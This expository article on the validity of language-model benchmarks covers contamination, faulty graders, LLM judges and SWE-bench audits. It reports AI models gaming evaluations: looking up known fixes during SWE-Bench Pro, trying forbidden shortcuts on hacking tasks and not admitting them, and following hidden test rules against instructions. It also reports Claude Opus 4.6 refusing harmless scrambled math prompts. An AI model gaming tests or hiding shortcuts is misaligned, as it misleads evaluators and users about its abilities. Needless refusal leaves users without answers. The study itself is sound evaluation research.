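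Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 62% to 15%, which is worse than random choice among five options. The filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, so wrong guesses are overrepresented in the questions that remain. This makes the new scores too low, and Asadi and colleagues recommend using them only to compare the models used in the filtering.

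Images matter more in some tests than in others. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online medical consultations in China, adding the images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some of them.

### Changing the surface and keeping the logic

Researchers check text-only tests by rewriting the problems. The best-known example, GSM-Symbolic, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used each one to generate 50 versions with new names and numbers. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

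In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of those models, all small by current standards, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. With only 100 underlying problems, they could easily have missed a small weakness in the other models. Still, the original conclusion had a validity problem because it treated difficulty with larger sums as a lack of reasoning.

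Newer models lose little accuracy when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Singh and colleagues compared the scores of 14 model configurations on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic and found an average drop of 2.4 percentage points, and only 1.3 for GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Scores fell by an average of 4.0 points on their own rewrites of GSM8K, which change the story but keep the calculation. That figure is probably too high, because the team removed many of the versions that three older models had all solved.

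Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much harsher changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Their 13 changes included reversing the order of the words, writing the text in zigzags across a grid, and alternating its words with those of a second problem. None of these affected the mathematics or the answer, and the prompt explained how to undo any change that needed decoding.

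GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. Some of their losses may come from the test's limit on response length, since the researchers counted any response that reached the limit as wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts with scrambled symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. The refusals would still leave a user without an answer, but they are not evidence of weak mathematics.

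Even the leading models still do worse after some changes to how a problem is written. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked across the grid in rows, but 65% when it ran in columns. Ordinary typing errors can also lower scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 97 of 100 GSM8K problems in their clean form, but 93 with one kind of typing error and 82 with another.

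Random rewrites of a test item can also miss the versions on which a model does worst. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for those versions and found performance drops up to five times as large as with random rewrites, though only in older open models. A model with a small average drop may therefore still do badly on a few versions.

Hao and colleagues tested 18 models on shallow and deep changes to 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates. Renaming the variables lowered scores slightly. Changing the setting while keeping the plan of the proof lowered them much more, and the gap remained large for the strongest models. They conclude that the main remaining weakness is carrying a plan over to a new setting. But the models may do worse simply because the new versions are harder. In the paper's worked example, a problem about a buoy made of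 two cones becomes one about a single cone, and the answer changes from a simple expression to the root of a cubic equation.

### Estimating an ability from many scores

Validity can also be tested statistically. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores for unrelated abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Discriminant validity is hard to check in language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

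*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, compares three ways of dealing with this. In simplified form, let x be a model's benchmark scores, c its underlying abilities and s its size.

Latent factor models come from research on human intelligence. They assume that scores reflect abilities plus measurement error:

x = Λc + e

The matrix Λ records how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is the error. The equation does not include model size, so the main "ability" the method finds is largely a proxy for size.

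Observational scaling laws, a method from computer science, compress a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers. Researchers treat these numbers as the model's capabilities and use them to predict its results on other tasks. The method has no term for measurement error (e), so the effects of a wrong answer key or a leaked question end up in the capability estimate.

Kearns combines the two, letting size influence abilities and abilities influence scores:

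c = Bs + u

x = Λc + e

Here B is the effect of size, and u is the part of each ability that size does not explain. Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The combined model gave a simpler explanation of the scores than the factor model, and it predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law model.

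If estimated abilities predict scores on benchmarks left out of the estimation, that is good evidence that they are more than quirks of particular tests. It does not show that they are named correctly, because a shortcut that raises scores on every benchmark in the collection would also look like an ability.

### What a narrow test can predict

A test may be useful even if nobody can say which ability it measures. An employer who found that a short arithmetic quiz predicted which bookkeepers would be reliable could use it without a theory of reasoning. A model's score on school mathematics might be useful in the same way.

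*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this among recent mathematics tests. The researchers prepared matching versions of 100 problem templates in 15 languages. They predicted a model's score in a language they had left out to within 6 percentage points, using facts such as the model's size and how much text exists online in each language. Adding results from ten templates in that language reduced the error to about 4 points. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which languages need a full test.

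The forecast explains 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how well particular models perform in particular languages, which is what a buyer is likely to ask about. It would therefore be a poor way to find the one model that is unusually bad at Danish. It also predicts only another score on the same kind of mathematics problem.

To use a mathematics score to choose a model for sizing boilers, the heating firm would need a separate measure of success, such as the share of a model's recommendations that an engineer accepts unchanged. It would need to collect this measure for many models, including some released after it had settled on a rule for predicting success from the score. The score would also have to predict success better than a model's size or release date does, since newer and larger models tend to improve at many things at once.

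The relationship must also hold among the models the firm is considering. A near-perfect correlation across models of very different sizes may still not help the firm choose between two that score 96% and 97%. Benchmark papers rarely provide such evidence. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 31% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

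## Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

A benchmark can contain well-chosen questions and still give a misleading score, because graders make mistakes too. Let a be the share of items that a model really gets right, r the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and w the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The reported score is

score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Suppose r and w are both 5%. A model that gets half the items right will score exactly 50%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A model that gets 99% right will score only 94.1%, and about five of the six points it loses are due to the grader's mistakes. Grading errors that nobody noticed while models were weak can therefore account for most of the points a strong model loses. No simple correction will fix this, because r and w usually differ between models.

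### Answer keys

Sometimes the stored answer is wrong. In one question from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, the text gives the number of bags of cookies as 14 and the task is to find that number, but the answer in the key is 2. More often the question itself is flawed, as in a GSM8K problem that starts with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty. Graders can also compare replies with the key too literally. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark item with the answer "$5", for which the grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.

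Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested several leading models on 3,662 questions from fifteen older benchmarks to find out how common such faults are. They then inspected by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong, and removed 662 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken. More than half of these came from a single set of questions about photographs, but even without that set, about one question in ten was removed. In GSM8K, 26 of the 300 questions they checked were bad and one more had a wrong answer key. Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K at the time, so the share of faulty questions was larger than the models' error rate.

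These counts are minimums. If every model reads an ambiguous question the way its writer did, nobody inspects it.

Researchers tend to drop a benchmark once scores reach 90–95%, because they assume the remaining errors come from the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues tested that assumption by cleaning fifteen benchmarks, which left 3,000 questions in what they call "platinum" benchmarks. Faulty labels explained more than half of the apparent failures on most of the fifteen, but on most of them no model answered every cleaned question correctly either. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models said "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Researchers can easily miss a systematic weakness like that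 if they attribute all the remaining errors to bad labels.

The published results cover models available in January 2025, so they don't show how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes. Even a perfect score on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.1%, by the rule of three.

Checking questions by hand is slow, so Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford have partly automated the search. Their method uses statistics to find questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model explain what might be wrong with each question before a person decides. According to Stanford HAI, 84% of the questions it flagged across nine benchmarks had real flaws, though that figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions it missed. After the researchers revised the questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place in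 one comparison.

### SWE-bench and its tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark that grades code by running automatic tests. It uses real bug reports and feature requests that developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model gets the text of the report or request and the code from before the developers' change, and has to write its own change.

The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model has never seen. The first group failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix, so it should show whether the bug is fixed. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it should show whether anything else is broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

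The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix may be just as good and still fail. OpenAI knew about this problem, and in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified, and companies soon quoted their scores on it in nearly every major model release.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To investigate the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

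In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests depended on details missing from the description. One task is to change a diagram tool, and its tests import the function `get_annotation`. A model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three faults. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

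OpenAI had chosen tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a model could legitimately score at most 83.6%. The best reported score was already within three points of that.

Some models also passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

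That looked like contamination, so OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so a separate check looked for cases in which it had revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix from a fragment of one description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the wording and the fix for a task from the task's ID number alone. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points of a score came from memory.

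On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorised fixes on SWE-Bench Pro.

### A broken benchmark with a score of 80%

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public, but they also come from the history of existing projects. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

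In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from projects' stored history instead of working them out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Replacing it with another test raised the index score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, above that of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

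In July OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 (27.4%) as broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

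If 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct solution, no honest score could have exceeded 70%. How did a model reach 80.3%?

That score means the model passed about 587 tasks, which must include some of the broken ones. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so even if the model solved all of those, it also passed about 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken ones.

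OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. One of them inflates scores, because the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks (about 69) according to the engineers, and in 4.1% (30) according to the agents' review. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, it must also have passed at least 36 other broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents'.

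The other three categories should mostly lower scores: tests that require unstated details, descriptions that omit requirements, and descriptions that mislead. The Decoder describes a task of the last kind in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two. A model can still pass such a task if it guesses what the test requires, perhaps from the conventions of the surrounding code, or if it remembers or copies the original fix. The audit does not report how much each of these contributed, so nobody can recover the true score by dividing the reported one by 0.7 or any other number.

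Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without saying which tasks it considered broken, so outsiders can't identify them. He argues that every leaderboard score should come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner tasks. That seems a modest request, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already added footnotes about memorisation to their own scores.

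### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even if the tests are correct and the model passes them legitimately, the project's maintainers might still reject the code because, for example, it is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks from the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human developers, knowing only that some of the fixes they saw came from people. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had already adopted all 47.

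So a rejection does not always mean that the code is bad. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the human rate, so that an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the automatic tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR found no sign that the maintainers grew stricter as they saw the same task again.

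The gap looks even larger when measured by task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the automatic tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of getting the maintainers' approval only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

METR assumed that the maintainers would have refused any fix that failed the tests. OpenAI found that the tests can fail correct code, which suggests that this assumption was too harsh on some fixes, although OpenAI looked specifically at tasks that models kept failing. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, but METR had not chosen these at random. The study's newest model dates from September 2025, and METR could not tell whether the gap was closing.

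FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, is meant to grade solutions by the maintainers' standards. Its maker, Cognition, sells the AI coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers listed "blockers", faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and the others earn points for quality.

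The grader runs ordinary tests. It also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail if they detect the bug, and checks that the model has not changed unrelated files. One language model judges readability, and another adapts the reference tests when a solution uses different names from the original. Adapting the tests addresses the `get_annotation` problem, but it creates a new risk that the language model will change a test so that an incorrect solution passes.

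One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program works correctly now, but if somebody changes where the function sends its output, the first line will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, although an ordinary test would have passed it.

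Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has harder tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The share of solutions that a maintainer would accept is at least as high as the score, because a solution without blockers can still lose points for quality. Cognition also chose the tasks to be difficult.

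Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than its rivals, but elsewhere in the same announcement they give 81% as the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks are kept private to prevent leaks, so outsiders cannot easily check either claim. Even code that experienced developers have accepted is evidently not a perfect answer key. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project adopted, and in one case Cognition found a security hole in the adopted code.

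### Language models as judges

Having people grade essays or replies to worried customers is slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model instead. They usually show the model a question with two answers and ask which is better, or ask it to score one answer against a list of criteria.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 model judges through about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of answers that human experts had compared in pairs, the best judges agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

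κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts on 84.9% of the pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51.

Chance agreement can't explain the whole difference, although Norman and colleagues say it does. They put chance agreement at about one in three, since a judge can choose either answer or call a tie, and at that level 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The 84.9% excludes every pair that the experts called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects disagreement over ties, which is still a weakness in a judge but a less alarming one.

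JudgeBench is a more demanding check, because its 350 items have objectively right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked the right answer 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 81% and GPT-4o 67%, while guessing would give 50%. Several of these models normally reason in writing before they answer, but the researchers had switched that off, which may have lowered the scores. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that shares people's tastes may be poor at spotting errors.

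Asking a grader to judge the same answers again does not show whether it is biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, but when researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders, it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position.

The order of the answers affects newer judges much less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026 and two older ones on pairs of answers in which one was labelled as better. They counted how many verdicts changed when they introduced a cue that should make no difference, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. By this measure, swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 models, against 37 and 21 for the older ones.

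Other cues still changed verdicts, including an emotional tone and an invented citation attached to the better answer. All five 2026 judges chose the better answer less often when the researchers padded it with extra words, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padded answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the better answer, before and after the cues.

| Judge | User questions, before | User questions, after | Maths and science, before | Maths and science, after |
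|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 72% | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 74% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 74% | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 67% | 98% | 81% |

The large drops in maths and science probably overstate the judge's bias. Both answers in those pairs reach the right result, and the "better" one is only clearer. Padding it or rewriting it in an angry tone may well make it less clear, in which case the judge's verdict should change. It is also reasonable for a judge to mark an answer down for a made-up citation. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and only new human verdicts on the altered answers could show how much of the change is bias.

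The evidence on whether model judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts on MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the five models it tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A judge that shows little length bias on ordinary pairs of answers may still react strongly to deliberate padding, so testers need to check a model judge on the kind of answers it will grade. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that take images as well as text and found that they tended to score their own answers higher than other models' answers. A similar bias could affect the results when a company grades its new model with one of its older ones.

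Adding a second judge may help less than expected, because judges that fail on the same prompts cannot correct one another by voting. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper models that return a probability for each verdict instead of writing an explanation. These models had more biases than the 2026 judges, but largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of both groups, with a correlation of 0.95.

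### When more than one answer is right

Some disagreement between a grader and a model is nobody's mistake. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats this mathematically. Let X be the request and Y the answer that the grader is looking for. The share of the uncertainty about Y that the request removes is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads the request, and I(X; Y) measures how much the request tells us about it. No model that sees only the request can do better than R* on this measure, however large it is. Majumdar splits the shortfall in two:

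1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The δᵣ part comes from missing facts that somebody could have supplied. For example, one more sentence giving the number of working days would settle the GSM8K problem about Watson's wages in April. The δᵤ part comes from matters of taste. If a customer asks for a friendly letter to a landlord, there is no single correct letter, however much extra information the customer provides.

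But R* depends on which answers the grader treats as equivalent. Two programs with different code can do the same job, so comparing their text gives a low ceiling, while running them gives none. Majumdar allows for this in code. The same applies to the letter if the grader checks that the letter gives the right dates and requests the repair, instead of comparing it with a model letter.

When the better answer is a matter of taste, the people who supply the labels disagree. Suppose 70% of readers prefer letter A to letter B. A judge that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. If a benchmark has many such pairs and stores one reader's choice as the right answer for each, about 30% of that judge's verdicts will count as errors. Some of the wrong verdicts on user questions in the table above may reflect this kind of disagreement, because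 the people who built those collections marked one answer as preferred even where the other may have been as good. A tester can check by asking several people about each pair and recording how they split.

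## How leaked questions and training towards the test raise scores

Even an error-free grader gives full marks for a memorised answer. A trainee heating engineer could score 95% in a written exam by knowing the trade, but also by seeing the paper beforehand, drilling questions in the examiners' style, or looking up answers on a phone during the exam. A model's score can be raised in similar ways. Its training data may contain the test items, which researchers call contamination. Its developer may train it on tasks that resemble the test items but don't include them. An agent with access to the internet or a project's files may find the answers during the test.

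### Test items in the training data

Benchmark questions can contaminate training data without any bad intent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, explains that they can enter through web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, or public datasets that include the test questions.

Training on leaked test questions can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A version trained on 15,000 clean samples averaged 42% across six benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, averaged 53%. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean samples, averaged 61%. The contaminated version still failed 60% of the problems from the 2025 AIME competition, even though it had trained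 on them.

Developers can search their own training data for overlap with benchmarks. The K2-Horizon team looked for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a training document shared with a benchmark item, scored the match, and deleted documents that scored 0.85 or higher. They found little contamination, but they concede that the search misses paraphrased or translated items. They removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Buyers can't run this search, because most leading developers keep their training data private. *Test of Time* (2025) notes that some of these developers release the model itself.

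Outsiders can instead check whether a model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models this way. Base models have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with their answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

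An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. By that rule, 96% of the items in the programming benchmark HumanEval and 80% of those in GSM8K were leaked for ERNIE, compared with 9% and 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

A model may have seen a test and learned its answers without being able to quote the questions. A match also doesn't prove that a model has seen the question. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can often produce one from the other, and 13–14% of it counted as leaked for all four models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a test in which models guess a hidden part of a question. Three leading models guessed correctly less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, but they still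 sometimes succeeded, possibly because the answer options followed a pattern.

To measure the effect of the leaks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. That correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between the questions ERNIE recited and those it did not. ERNIE did not recite 19.9% of the GSM8K questions, and correct answers to those made up 17.2 points of its score, so it got about 86% of them right, compared with 92% of the questions it recited. It also solved all six of the HumanEval problems that it had not recited. But if the whole test set was in the training data, ERNIE had seen these questions too, and only new questions can show how well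 it would do on ones it had not seen.

### Fresh questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned in the style of GSM8K. People wrote them without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed about as many steps. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

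Most of the effort went into making the new problems in GSM1k as hard as the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. So if a model does clearly worse on GSM1k, harder questions are unlikely to be the reason.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. Even so, Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed test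 problems from the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

Evaluators can also use questions written after the model's training ended, such as last month's competition problems. This is cheaper than commissioning a matched set, but nobody has checked that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, so a lower score on them may just reflect a difficult competition. New questions can also be close copies of old ones, in which case using recent questions doesn't prevent leakage.

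### Training on tasks shaped like the test

A model's score can drop on fresh questions even if the old ones did not leak, because developers can tailor training data to a benchmark. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and kept the text that it scored highest. A developer can do this without adding any test questions, so an overlap search would find nothing. Developers can also adapt the harness to a benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how they may adjust prompts, time limits and error handling after seeing where an agent fails.

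If a benchmark resembles users' work, training a model towards it will also make the model better at that work. The gain in score is misleading to the extent that it depends on details of the test that users' tasks do not share.

MaxxBench, created by Lo and Lo in 2026, checks for this in programming. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun with two current models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, so its failure rate nearly doubled. Unlike GSM1k, the rerun had no trials with people to compare the difficulty of the two sets, so part of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

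A model may also follow rules that nobody gave it. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and does not mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four of the ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found such hidden rules in its work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A model that knows choral music might guess the usual ranges, so this example is weak evidence on its own. The original study, by Schaeffer and Räuker, has better evidence, because they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule. A customer who gave the edited instruction would get work that ignored it.

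### Answers found during the test

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent finds information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. This can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. How much it spoils a test depends on what the agent finds. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that only reveal which benchmark a question comes from, pages that give away some of the question's context, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

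In late 2025, models seemed to rarely succeed in looking up answers. CAISI reviewed its old logs and found that GPT-5 had used online solutions to solve hacking challenges in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 programming tasks, o3 twice copied from a later version of the code.

By 2026, looking up answers during the test was common on at least one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. An AI auditor read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8 on all the benchmark's public tasks. In 63% of its successes, Opus had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

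That drop is much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. If Opus had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%, so it could evidently solve most of them without the look-up. The 73.0% is still an imperfect measure of skill. Blocking the web also removes manuals that a programmer would normally consult, which may make the score too low, and it doesn't stop the model from using fixes it remembers from training.

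Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. These are some of the results, with each Claude and GPT model at the highest reasoning setting that Cursor tried:

| Model | Score with open access | Score with known fixes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

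Opus 4.8 scored 15 points higher than the older Opus 4.6 with open access but only 6 points higher with the fixes blocked, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Blocking the fixes also reversed the order of the other three models. Cursor had little to gain from publishing these results, since Composer is its own model.

Testers can block access only to the sources they think of. In CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. They found the shortcuts by reading logs, and only once agents were good enough to reach them.

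Reading logs also misses some cases. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut on hacking tasks. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, whereas Jain found the largest gaps among newer models. Both findings can be true because AISI counted attempts while Jain measured points gained, and a more capable model may cheat successfully more often without trying more often.

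### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A benchmark score is informative because it tends to rise with something users want. When companies compete on the score, they have a reason to raise it with the least effort, including by publishing only the best score from several variants of a model.

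Suppose a week of general improvement would raise both a model's benchmark score and the share of customers' questions it answers well by one point, while a week of practice on benchmark-style questions would raise the score by three points and the share by a fifth of a point. A company that investors judge by the score will choose the practice. After ten weeks, the score will have risen by 30 points and the share by two. Ten weeks of general improvement would have raised both by ten.

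The customers in this example still gain something, but the rising score exaggerates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

### Do the rankings survive?

Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, and researchers put them on the internet. The field still made progress, he explains, because researchers mainly needed to know which model was better, and rankings are often reliable even when the scores are not.

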